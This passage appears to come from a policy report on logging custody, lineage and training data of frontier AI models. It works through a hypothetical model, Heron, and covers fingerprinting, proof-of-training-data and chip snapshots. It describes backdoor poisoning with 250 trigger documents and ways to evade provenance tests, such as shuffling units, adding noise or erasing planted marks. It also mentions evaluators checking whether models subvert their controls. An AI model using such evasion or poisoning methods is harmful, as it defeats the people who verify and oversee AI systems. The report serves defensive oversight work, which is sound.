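The chain is reliable only if the developer reports every step. If the developer leaves out c4d8, the entry for 51ba has an unknown parent, and a reader can ask about it. But if the developer enters 51ba as a new model trained from scratch, the log looks correct, because a hash does not show which model another was made from. Honest staff also forget steps, and if they report 98 per cent of them, a chain of 20 steps has only a two-in-three chance of being complete.

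Recipients can push developers to report. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a gate that checks a model's signed claims before a company's systems accept it, and quarantines the model for a person to examine if the evidence is missing. They present a design and a plan for testing it, and acknowledge that it depends on enough developers supplying signed records. A gate gives honest developers a reason to keep the chain of records unbroken, much as browsers do for certificate authorities. It would not check a stolen copy of Heron that a thief runs on his own computers, because he would not install a gate there.

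### Letting an observer write the record

Software can also write lineage records automatically during training. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system from Intel Labs that hashes every file entering and leaving a training job. The job runs in a protected environment, similar to those used for key release, and the environment signs a record of the inputs, the outputs and the software that ran. Each record contains the hashes of its inputs' records, so a reader can trace a finished model back to its data. The system stores these records in a modified version of Rekor, Sigstore's log software.

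The Intel researchers tried Atlas on two fine-tuning jobs. One used BERT, a 2018 language model, and the other used a search-ranking program built on models with about 2 billion parameters. Atlas slowed training by less than 8 per cent. Eight per cent of a $200 million training run would be $16 million, but most of the overhead came from writing the records, so it may be a smaller share of a long run. The researchers call these measurements preliminary, and Heron is about a thousand times larger than the bigger test models. More seriously, Atlas did not yet fully cover GPUs, on which Heron's developer would do nearly all of its training.

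*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for special hardware by giving the training job to a neutral platform. The developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and some settings, but cannot run its own code. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, hashes all the files, and signs the record with its own key. In tests on small models, writing the record took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds, which was 3 per cent of the shortest training run (13 seconds) and 0.2 per cent of the longest (231 seconds).

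Both systems can detect a dataset or model that someone swapped or altered after the observer hashed it. Atlas is also meant to detect steps that ran out of order or on unapproved software. AIBoMGen would miss poisoned data in a valid format, because it does not check what a model would learn from the data. An attacker who broke out of the container could corrupt the training, and one who stole the platform's signing key could forge records.

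With a neutral observer, outsiders no longer have to take the developer's word for which files went into a training run and which came out. Instead, they have to trust the platform's operator or, with Atlas, the chip maker and whoever runs the log. The observer also records only the runs it hosts. If Heron's developer produced 7c09 on the platform and then trained it for another hour on its own machines, the platform's record would be accurate but would not include the extra training.

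AIBoMGen, which its designers present as a proof of concept, runs only a few approved types of training and does not yet link the records of successive runs. Frontier developers write their own training code and would be reluctant to upload their weights to someone else's platform, so a system like Atlas inside the developer's own data centre seems more realistic.

### Recording every training step

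These systems record what goes into a training run and what comes out, but an attacker could tamper with Heron at any of the 100,000 steps in between. Logging every step in full would take far more storage than logging the weights alone, because *AI Integrity* also lists the optimizer state, the running averages that the training software keeps for every parameter. At a typical 8 bytes per parameter, the optimizer state would add 16 terabytes per step for Heron.

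Hashing the weights at each step would take far less storage, at 32 bytes a step or 3.2 megabytes for the whole run. But the weights are supposed to change at every step, so an auditor would have no known correct hash to compare with and would have to repeat the step to see whether it gave the same result.

Repeated training runs usually don't produce identical weights, because computers round numbers, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. On a machine that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. During training, thousands of processors add up gradients in an order that can vary from run to run. The weights from two runs soon differ in their last digits, so their hashes differ too. Later training steps can magnify the differences between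 the weights.

An auditor could accept small differences, but an attacker could then hide small changes among them, much as a thief could hide stolen plutonium within the measurement error. Developers can also force processors to add numbers in a fixed order, though this usually makes them somewhat slower. *AI Integrity* calls repeatable training promising but says it needs more research. If it worked at this scale, Heron's developer could save the weights and optimizer state every thousand steps, which would take 1,800 terabytes of storage, and an auditor could rerun a few randomly chosen stretches.

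### Testing for a common ancestor

If a model is found with no record, investigators have to test the model itself. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) sorts these tests by whether they examine a model's weights, internal activity or answers.

Tests on weights can give very strong evidence. Training begins with random numbers, and *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) defines two models as independent if their starting numbers were chosen separately. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units in an arbitrary order. Swapping units 5 and 9, along with their connections, would not change the model's answers, but ordinary fine-tuning does not reorder the units.

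The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If 7c09 descends from a41f, each unit should match the unit with the same number. If the models are unrelated, the matches are in random order. With only 20 units, the chance of them all matching in the right order by luck is about one in 2 billion billion.

Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs among 21 models of the same design. Their test found all 69 related pairs, and the probability of such close matches by chance was too small for the computer to store. One of the models, Llemma, was trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used for its parent, Llama 2. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a model that leaked from Mistral, descends from Meta's Llama 2.

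The check for false alarms used two models trained on the same data, starting from different random numbers. The lowest probability across 16 results was 0.027, about what chance would produce.

A thief could defeat this test by shuffling the units, so the researchers built a second version that compares two parts of each layer. The thief has to shuffle both parts in the same way to keep the model working, so the two comparisons still agree. This version also found every related pair, even when the researchers retrained one layer's units from scratch. Its probabilities are no longer provably exact, but they behaved as exact ones should on the 141 independent pairs.

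Other tests use features that shuffling cannot change. Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, use singular values, which measure how strongly a table of weights stretches its inputs and stay the same when its rows are reordered. They report good results after fine-tuning, compression and pruning (removing some of the parameters). *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) reduces each layer to a single number, so a log entry could easily include the result. Changes to a model can disturb fingerprints based on its weights, so *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) instead measures how the model's internal representation of a text changes from layer to layer.

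Weight-based fingerprints typically weaken after merging, according to the survey, so 51ba might be harder to recognise than 7c09. They are also weak after distillation. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent if it started from its own random numbers, even if it learned everything from Heron's answers. This helps investigators distinguish a stolen file from copied abilities.

### Testing the answers alone

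A company accused of using stolen weights is unlikely to hand them over. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) describe a test that requires only the model's answers. They send random prompts with no obvious continuation to the suspect model and its supposed parent, and count how often both produce the same next token. Because unrelated models also agree sometimes, they measure the suspect's agreement with a set of unrelated control models for comparison.

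Suppose the suspect model agrees with e2b6 on 46 per cent of 3,000 prompts, and with the closest control on 38 per cent. If the true rates were equal, a gap that large would appear less than once in a billion tests. With only 100 prompts, it would appear in about one test in eight, which is far too often to justify an accusation.

The researchers tried this on more than 600 public models. When the test named a parent model, it was correct 90 to 95 per cent of the time, and it recognised 80 to 90 per cent of the derived models. When they tested one particular parent, as Heron's developer would, nearly every positive result was correct. The controls have to be well chosen, though, because with four random controls in the more varied of two collections, fewer than 10 per cent of positive results were correct. The largest models had 4 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how well these figures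 would apply to Heron.

Asking more questions helped the test recognise more derived models, but it also produced more false alarms, because the test began to pick up resemblances with other causes. Distillation could be one such cause, since a model that a rival trained on Heron's answers might agree with Heron unusually often even if the rival never had the file. A match on answers is therefore a good reason to demand the weights for a closer test, but weak proof of theft.

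Nikolić and colleagues also assume that nobody has adapted the suspect model to evade the test. *Stemma* (2026) is designed to recognise a model even if its host runs it with different settings, but it relies on the same assumption. Someone who had stolen a frontier model would have a strong reason to try to evade these tests, for example by adding a little noise to the model's answers.

### A different mark in each copy

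None of these tests can distinguish the evaluator's copy of Heron from the cloud provider's. To find out who leaked it, the developer can train different secret answers into each copy before handing it over. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) describes how to plant pairs of a key and a response. The key is a short, ordinary-looking text, so a thief cannot easily filter it out. The response is a sensible but slightly unusual next word.

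The software chooses the planted response by ranking the possible next tokens by probability, skipping the most likely ones, which together account for 80 per cent of the probability, and picking one of the next three at random. After "On rainy Sundays we stay in and", the most likely words might be "watch", "read" and "play", and the planted response might be "bake".

The researchers planted 24,576 of these fingerprints in an 8-billion-parameter model, about a hundred times as many as earlier methods allowed, with little loss in the model's quality. After they fine-tuned the model on a standard set of instructions, more of the fingerprints survived than with two earlier designs.

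The developer does not need all of them to survive. If it tries M keys and m of them get the planted response, the chance of wrongly identifying an unrelated model is at most

exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/3)²)

The 3 is the number of tokens the software chose from. The limit is about one in 1.5 million for 60 matches out of 100, but it rises to 41 per cent for 40 matches, which makes 40 matches almost worthless as evidence. A thief could therefore escape identification by training the model long enough to erase most of the fingerprints, though the training would cost money and might damage the model.

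The developer should use each key only once, because whoever runs the suspect model could see the key and block it afterwards. At 100 keys per test, 24,576 fingerprints are enough for 245 tests. Marking each copy normally takes a separate training run, which would be expensive with thousands of recipients. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) describes a generator that instead turns a short description of the recipient into a small change to the weights. Heron has only a few outside custodians, but a cheap method would let its developer also mark a separate copy for each research team.

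Custodians could also work together to remove the marks. If the evaluator and the cloud provider averaged their copies, the marks unique to each might weaken. *BlackCATT* (2026), which studies models that several organisations train together, found that simple marks for each copy were not enough to identify participants who did this.

One defence is to give each pair of custodians a set of fingerprints that appears only in their two copies. If the two copies are averaged, the shared fingerprints should survive and point to that pair. Ten custodians make 45 pairs, so at 100 fingerprints per pair each copy would carry 900, well within what Nasery and colleagues achieved. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a harsher method for image generators, which marks the copies so that any combination of them stops working.

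No marking scheme helps if the thief takes a copy that the developer never marked. The engineer who copied a41f on 12 March took it from the developer's own store, where the original was probably unmarked. A leaked model without marks would suggest that somebody took it from that store, but an outside custodian could also have erased the marks.

### How the log and the fingerprints work together

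Putting a different fingerprint in each custodian's copy of a model changes the weights, so each copy would have its own hash. If an unaltered copy leaked, its hash would identify one custodian in the log rather than everyone who held the model. If the thief had changed the weights, the hash would no longer match, but the fingerprint might still identify the custodian.

The log can also protect against false accusations. A dishonest developer could search a rival's model for odd answers and claim to have planted them. To rule this out, the entry for the evaluator's loan could include a hash of the fingerprint list. The developer could later reveal the list to prove that it chose the keys and responses before the evaluator received the file.

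Recognition tests can in turn expose gaps in the log. If the developer logged 51ba as a new model, an auditor could compare its weights with those of a41f and might find that the two were related. The auditor would need the right to examine both files, and the developer would have to keep a41f after retiring it.

A fingerprint cannot show whether a copy is authorised, since the cloud provider's legitimate copy contains one too. Investigators need the log for that. What they can learn depends on what turns up:

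| What investigators find | What they can check | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|
| An unaltered file | Its hash against the log | Which logged file it is, and who held it |
| An altered file | Its weights against Heron's, then the planted fingerprints | That it descends from Heron, and perhaps whose copy it was |
| An online service | Its answers, then the planted fingerprints | That it resembles Heron, and perhaps whose copy it is running |

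All these checks need a file or a service to examine, so neither the log nor the fingerprints can reveal a copy that nobody has found.

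## What is different about training data?

An unrecorded copy of Heron's weights means that somebody has broken a rule, but an extra copy of a web page from its training corpus does not, because the page's owner, several search engines and most rival developers also have the page. Tracking who holds copies therefore makes sense only for the exclusive parts of a corpus, such as conversations that the developer paid contractors to write. For everything else, the useful record covers which documents went in, where they came from, what right the developer had to use them, and what the developer took out.

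Suppose Heron's corpus has 20 billion documents averaging 1,000 tokens each, or about 80 terabytes of text. A summary of the record might look like this:

| Source | Documents kept | Right claimed | Removed before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | 19.8 billion | None recorded | 30 billion duplicates and spam pages |
| Public code | 150 million | Licence label on the hosting site | 20 million files with no label |
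| News archive | 50 million | Contract with the publisher | 3,000 articles the publisher withdrew |

A corpus is harder to track than weights because it has billions of parts, each with its own origin and legal status. It is easier to track in other ways. Training doesn't alter the documents, so a hash recorded beforehand still matches afterwards. People can read a document, unlike a table of weights, and an outsider can often compare the developer's copy of a public page with someone else's.

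### Signing the corpus before training

The developer can make a fixed record of the corpus before training starts. In *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, Sharif (2026) proposes that the developer hash each document separately, build a Merkle tree from the hashes, and sign the top value together with the number of documents and the date. The signed record for the finished weights then includes a hash of the corpus record, which links the two records. The proposal is one company's draft, expires in October 2026, and is not an internet standard, but its components are well tested.

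Hashing training data takes little computing. At 2 gigabytes a second, one processor would hash Heron's corpus in about 11 hours. The hashes would take up 640 gigabytes, and a proof that one document is in the tree would need 35 hashes, or 1,120 bytes.

If a witness countersigns the top value before training, the developer can't later replace a pirated novel in the declared corpus with a licensed one. The developer can also prove to a court that the novel was there without revealing any other document. It can prove that a novel was absent too, because the corpus is complete before anyone signs it. To make this possible, the developer sorts the hashes into numerical order before building the tree. If a novel's hash would fall between two adjacent hashes, the novel isn't in the tree. An auditor has to check once that the whole list is in order.

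This proof of absence covers only one exact sequence of bytes. A copy scraped from a website will nearly always differ somewhere from the publisher's own file, perhaps in a page footer or a line break, so the developer could train Heron on the scraped copy and still prove that the publisher's file was absent.

Software can find near-copies by comparing short runs of words. An article of 1,000 words contains 996 runs of five consecutive words. Changing one word in the middle alters five of them and leaves 991 intact, so the two versions still look almost identical. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends this kind of fuzzy matching for removing duplicates, which can skew a model's training. A publisher could look for its books this way, but only if the developer let someone search the text or a detailed index of it, because the signed top value isn't enough. Even then, the search would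 probably miss translations and close paraphrases.

### What security agencies advise

In May 2025, the NSA, CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly recommended a signed database of where data came from, with an "immutable, append-only ledger of data changes". Under their advice, the organisation signs the original data, and anyone who revises it signs the revision. A lasting change, such as cropping an image, becomes a new entry. Before each training run, the organisation verifies the database's certificate and aborts the run if the check fails.

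The agencies say such a ledger helps ensure that no single party can manipulate the data undetected. That claim is too strong if the developer is the ledger's only keeper and there are no witnesses.

Hashes stop one cheap attack. Some public datasets are lists of links to images, and some of the linked domains have expired. An attacker who buys those domains can put anything there. The agencies estimate that controlling enough of a dataset for this attack typically costs about $1,000, and as little as $60 in one case. If the dataset's curator publishes a hash of each image beside its link, anyone who downloads the images can discard those that have changed.

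The defence fails when the bad material is already in the data when it is first hashed. Wikipedia takes snapshots at known times, so an attacker can edit pages just before one and get the edits into it before volunteers correct them. The agencies cite an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia in this way. An ordinary web crawl has no trusted earlier version to compare with. The agencies suggest trusting a crawled item only if it appears on many different sites, but this would also throw out a lot of good material that appears only once.

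The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published guidance on AI supply chains in October 2025, and agencies from seven other countries joined a revised version in March 2026. The guidance covers models, software, hardware and outside services as well as data. The revision added a section on quarantining and testing outside data before it reaches internal systems, according to a list of changes in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026). In the full text, published in New Zealand as NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the agencies also ask organisations to keep an AI bill of materials, which lists a system's components.

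The revised guidance describes the limits of hashes more clearly, warning that they check data only against its source and miss any changes made before publication. It says methods that would show every change since a dataset's creation are still "being developed". Developers do not have to follow either document, and the 2025 one is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work.

### How often the labels are wrong

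The "right claimed" column is the weakest part of Heron's record. Sharif's format has a field that reads "all_licensed": true, and the developer fills it in. This is another example of the first-mile problem, and there is evidence that the problem can be serious.

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) audited 1,858 text datasets that developers use for fine-tuning. Legal and machine-learning experts traced each dataset to its creators and compared the licence they found with the label on three popular hosting sites. Between 69 and 72 per cent of the labels were missing, depending on the site. The experts found licences for all but about 30 per cent of the datasets, so in most cases of a missing label, a licence existed but hadn't been copied to the site.

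The audit also reports that the sites' labels were too permissive in 16 to 29 per cent of cases. Most of those cases are restricted datasets with no label, which a cautious developer would avoid. A wrong label is more dangerous. On Hugging Face, the best-known of the three sites, 462 datasets had a label allowing commercial use:

| What the auditors found | Datasets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The licence did allow commercial use | 176 | 38% |
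| No licence for the data | 164 | 35% |
| Non-commercial or academic use only | 122 | 26% |

A developer who relied on these labels would have been right less than half the time. Contributors had often assumed that the licence for a project's code also covered its data. The auditors counted datasets containing OpenAI's outputs as non-commercial because OpenAI's terms forbid using those outputs to build competing models. That choice is disputed, and without it the figure in the last row might be lower.

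The labels have probably improved since then. Only 12 per cent of the datasets released in 2023 had no licence, compared with roughly 50 to 80 per cent of those from before 2022. But the audit covered curated datasets whose creators usually wrote a paper about them. For most of the web crawl, nobody has written down any terms, and signing the corpus would not add them.

### 250 documents

A record of sources matters more if a few bad documents in a huge corpus can do harm. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish, to teach the models to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

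Souly and colleagues found that the attack worked on every size of model tested with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. The largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, which made no real difference, even though the 250 documents were only 0.00016 per cent of their training data. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a model to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger.

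Heron is about 150 times larger than the largest model in the experiment, so the number might not hold for it. The planted behaviour, producing gibberish, was also fairly harmless, and later training on clean data slowly weakened one of the backdoors. Still, the results cast doubt on one piece of advice the NSA had given a few months earlier, to add clean data until it outnumbers the poison.

Spot checks are very unlikely to find so few documents. If 250 of Heron's 20 billion documents are poisoned, an inspector who reads a million at random has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing even one, and might not recognise it. The log is more useful after somebody discovers the backdoor. It can show which source the documents came from, what else the developer took from that source, and, with lineage records for the weights, which models to check.

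### Was the declared data the data used?

A developer that has signed one corpus may still have trained on another, or on the signed one plus a million stolen books. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a way to check, which they call proof-of-training-data:

1. The developer combines the hashes of all the documents, plus a short random number, into a single value called the seed.
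2. The seed determines both the model's random starting weights and the order in which it reads the documents.
3. The developer trains the model and saves checkpoints at regular intervals.
4. A verifier receives the data, the code and the checkpoints, and tests whether they fit together.

Changing one bit of one document changes the seed, which reshuffles the entire training order. So after training on one corpus, a developer can't easily invent a different one that fits the same checkpoints.

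To test the fit, the verifier uses the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just read. Its loss, the error in its predictions, is a little lower on recent documents than on similar ones it has never seen:

memorisation = average loss on unseen documents − loss on this document

Suppose Heron's loss on unseen documents stays at 2.00, while its loss on a certain news article falls from 2.00 before the segment of training that contains it to 1.95 at the next checkpoint. Memorisation of the article has then risen from 0 to 0.05. One article is weak evidence, but if thousands of articles supposedly from a segment show no rise, the model probably wasn't trained on them. Testing 1 per cent of the documents this way would take about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training.

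This test catches a developer who claims data it didn't use, but not one who leaves out data it did use, because the verifier doesn't know which documents to test. To find undeclared data, the verifier has to rerun the training from one checkpoint to the next and compare the result with the developer's. In experiments on GPT-2, a small 2019 model, this exposed extra material that made up 5 per cent of one segment when that material was computer code and the rest was web text.

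Rerunning training is expensive, so the verifier has to choose which segments to check. If Heron's run has 100 segments, rerunning five costs 5 per cent as much as the full training, or $10 million for a $200 million run. If the developer slipped undeclared data into half the segments, a random selection of five has a 97 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If the developer used only one segment, the chance is 5 per cent. The verifier can narrow the search when the addition is large, because the weights move unusually far, but not when it is modest.

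Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors, since both may involve very little data. If 250 poisoned documents were spread evenly through Heron's training data, each segment would contain two or three of them among 200 million others. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own data during training, so nobody can hash it in advance. The verifier also sees the developer's data, weights and code, which few developers would allow without strong safeguards.

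Rerunning training does not exactly reproduce the original result because of rounding differences, so *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) concludes that in this setting "a hash mismatch proves nothing". It suggests using hashes for the steps that do repeat exactly, such as preparing the data, and finding other evidence for the training itself.

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) compare reruns more precisely in *OVIG*. They first run the declared training on several types of chip to measure how much honest results differ, then rerun random segments and reject any whose gradients differ by more than that. None of the attacks they tried succeeded, and the checks added 14.3 per cent to the computation required. The earlier methods they tested, including Choi and colleagues', each failed in at least one setting against an attack designed to evade detection.

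Su and colleagues designed their system for a customer who pays a provider to fine-tune a model and wants to know that the provider followed instructions. Heron's developer, however, would write its own instructions. A poisoned document on the declared list would pass all of these tests, because they check only that the training matched the declaration.

More thorough checks cost more. *PoTS* (2025) describes an auditor who checks individual training steps as they happen, taking a third as long as the step itself. Checking every step of a $200 million run on similar hardware might therefore cost about $67 million. A cryptographic proof of the whole run would avoid showing the auditor any data, but *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls that prohibitively expensive for large language models. Its method instead proves properties of the finished model, which does not show what data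 the model was trained on.

### Snapshots taken by the chips

All these methods start with a training run that the developer has declared. If the developer trains Heron for another week on stolen books and tells nobody, there is no declaration to check. Shavit proposes a way to find such runs through the chips they run on in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023).

Built-in software would pause each chip at random moments and hash the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory. The chip would store the hash, and the developer would have to keep the weights. Inspectors would later pick chips at random, read their hashes, and ask for a full record of the training behind each hash, including the data. The developer could commit to the data in advance by having the chip log a hash of the data before training. The inspectors and the developer would test the record on a sealed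 group of computers that both trust, so the inspectors would never see the data.

The number of inspections needed depends on how much of the developer's hardware the run used. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and uses 4,000 of them for a year on a secret run of about 10²⁶ operations. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95 per cent chance of holding at least one from any given month. A randomly chosen chip then has about a 3.8 per cent chance (4 per cent × 95 per cent) of holding evidence of the run. Around 60 inspections over the year give a 90 per cent chance of finding that evidence.

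Shavit estimated that monitoring runs a tenth that size worldwide would require 232,000 chip inspections a year. That would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the IAEA's 280 in 2021. The estimate assumed 10 million chips in the world, each three times as fast as an NVIDIA H100.

Short training runs are much harder to catch. If the developer fine-tuned Heron on stolen books for one hour on 1,000 of its chips, those chips would take about four snapshots in total. Sixty random inspections would have roughly a 1 in 400 chance of finding one of them. So the system suits rules about very large training runs, but it would mostly miss a small amount of forbidden data added at the end.

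Shavit also assumes that inspectors know where all the chips are, and that tampering with the logging leaves physical traces. Many chips already sold in 2023 lacked the necessary security features. Chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and the proposal exempts some of them until somebody finds a reliable way to recognise training.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that developers could start keeping detailed training records within a year, and that partial rerunning would take one to five years to develop. They called the shared, trusted computers needed for rerunning "a tall order". They also noted that training software often repeats calculations to save memory, so a developer might hide other work in the difference between what a chip did and what the declared training required.

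Inspectors could instead look for undeclared work in the current a chip draws, without seeing any data. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports that this worked when the inspectors had reference recordings of every kind of declared work. When a recording was missing, the monitor could fail without any sign that it had. The test also checks only whether the chip is doing declared work, so it couldn't distinguish hidden training from honest training, let alone identify the documents.

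### Deleting data from a permanent record

Developers sometimes have to delete data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances, and a court may order a company to destroy copies it obtained unlawfully. An append-only log is designed never to delete anything. The NSA addresses this conflict only briefly, advising organisations to use an append-only database "where feasible" and accepting that they may need to delete older material.

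Most of the conflict disappears if the log never contains the documents. The developer stores the text elsewhere and logs only each document's hash, source and date, and the right it claimed to use the document. When it deletes a document, it adds an entry with the date and the reason. Deleting the text doesn't break the log's tree, because the tree was built from hashes.

Even a hash can give away personal data. If a document contains only a ten-digit phone number, anyone with the log can hash all 10 billion possible numbers within seconds and see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random value to each document before hashing it, and keeping that value with the document. Once the developer deletes both, nobody can connect the remaining hash to the text. A source web address that includes somebody's name reveals it without any guessing, so the address would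 also need to be hashed with a random value.

Deleting the random value protects a person who wants to be removed from the record, but it would harm a publisher who wants to prove that the developer copied a book, because the publisher could no longer show that its book matches the hash. If the material was obtained unlawfully, a court might want a neutral party to keep the random value, and perhaps a sealed copy of the text, until the case is over.

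Like the evaluator's entry for Heron, a deletion entry for a document proves only that somebody reported a deletion. Copies may survive in backups, on a contractor's laptop, in an earlier version of the corpus, or in the files of tokens that the training software reads. The original web page may still be online, and a later crawl could collect it again unless the developer keeps a list of what to exclude, which is itself a record of the deleted document.

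Heron may also have memorised the document. The March 2026 guidance warns that attackers can sometimes extract training data from a model that no longer has access to the original. Deleting a file from the corpus doesn't change a41f or any model descended from it. The log could at least list those models, so that the person who requested the deletion knows it didn't change them. Retraining without the document would remove its influence, but no developer will spend hundreds of millions of dollars to do that for one request.

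Deletion also makes the training harder to verify. A verifier can still calculate the seed, which needs only the hashes, but can't exactly rerun a segment whose documents are gone. A few missing documents among 200 million would hardly affect the result, but a large deletion would. A dishonest developer could exploit this by declaring the material it wanted to hide and later reporting that the law had required it to delete everything.

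## Who could hold the ledger for frontier models?

To catch a developer that uses a deletion order as cover, someone outside the company needs an earlier record and the right to compare it with what is left. That outsider does not need to hold the whole ledger, because the work can be divided into six jobs: writing entries, storing them, countersigning the log as a witness, reading the details, auditing them against the actual files, and punishing people who break the rules. American gun dealers, for example, write and store their own records, and a federal agency inspects them.

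Current plans for overseeing frontier AI assign some of these jobs, but hardly any cover custody. The exceptions are the EU code, which asks developers to keep an inventory of copies, and an unpublished US framework from August 2026, which reportedly calls for a log of who accesses a model. Evaluators' agreements, the auditors that six companies have promised to hire, the bills before Congress and the proposed model registries focus mostly on how models behave and how companies manage risk. Proposals for verification between states mostly involve tracking chips. Any of these could still supply people, legal powers or money for a custody log.

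### The developer

Heron's developer creates the checkpoints, approves the loans and runs many of the machines, so it can log most events automatically and cheaply. It would also suffer most from a theft, which gives it a good reason to keep an accurate log for its own security team.

The developer's incentives change once outsiders use the log to check its conduct. Suppose it has promised a regulator that at most two outside organisations will hold a41f. If it then logs a third loan, the entry would be evidence against it. But nobody else can write most of the entries, so any workable design needs the developer to write them and somebody else to check the log.

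### Cloud and chip companies

A cloud provider has its own evidence of what happens on its machines, including how much storage a customer rents and how much data leaves its data center. It collects this evidence during its ordinary work, much as European pharmacists check a manufacturer's entries whenever they dispense a pack. Heron's log lists 3 terabytes at the provider, 2 for a41f and 1 for e2b6. If the developer's storage there has grown by 5 terabytes, an inspector can ask about the other 2.

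However, the large cloud companies are not neutral. Google and Microsoft train their own models, Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. TradeLens showed how reluctant companies are to write to a competitor's ledger. A provider might lose one of its biggest customers if it reported a missing entry. It also holds copies itself, so it would be checking its own custody. Developers that run their own data centres have no separate provider to hold the ledger.

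NVIDIA sells to nearly every developer, so it depends less on any one of them, and its hardware can already supply the evidence needed to release a key. But an AI chip can add to the record only when somebody runs the model, so the engineer's copy of a41f could sit on an ordinary disk for years without any chip recording it.

### Auditors and evaluators

Outside evaluators have expertise that few regulators can match, and some now work inside the developers' offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a six-person team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. The team has desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The update also set out a test of independence, under which evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

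Anthropic has not announced a custody log as part of this arrangement, and METR's job is to assess risks, incidents and safety practices. Still, six people with that much access could ask for a list of copies and check it against the servers. No outsider could do that a year earlier.

Outside evaluators might not be able to publish what they find. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in preset categories, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic decides what falls into them. The categories include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures, according to Сизов's Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified,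 without revealing what Anthropic removed.

An early test came within weeks, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, a broader right than redacting only preset categories, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

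A British House of Commons committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland office, replied on 4 December that the company could not supply the unredacted report. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off.

Redaction would do less damage to a custody audit than to a study of research speed. A public list of where every copy of Heron is stored would help thieves, so most readers should not have it. They need a reliable statement of whether the files on the disks matched the log, so the developer should have no right to redact it.

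OpenAI's terms are tighter. In November 2026, the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which all study how AI models behave. The four groups can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's pledge.

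The known assignments have little to do with custody. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people spending four months examining whether models try to subvert their alignment (their training to behave as intended) or the controls on them.

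Apollo insisted on the right to explain publicly what limited its work, and soon used it. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent a definite finding. Apollo could disclose the restriction but could not remove it. An auditor looking for unlogged copies would be in the same position if the developer declined to open a server room.

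In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR lacks the independence and staff to be a check on the company, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre where some of those employees also have desks. Such ties matter less for counting files than for judging risk, because a second inspector can repeat a count. But his point about authority is hard to answer. Anthropic compares the arrangement to examiners who work inside large banks, but a bank has no power to remove its examiners.

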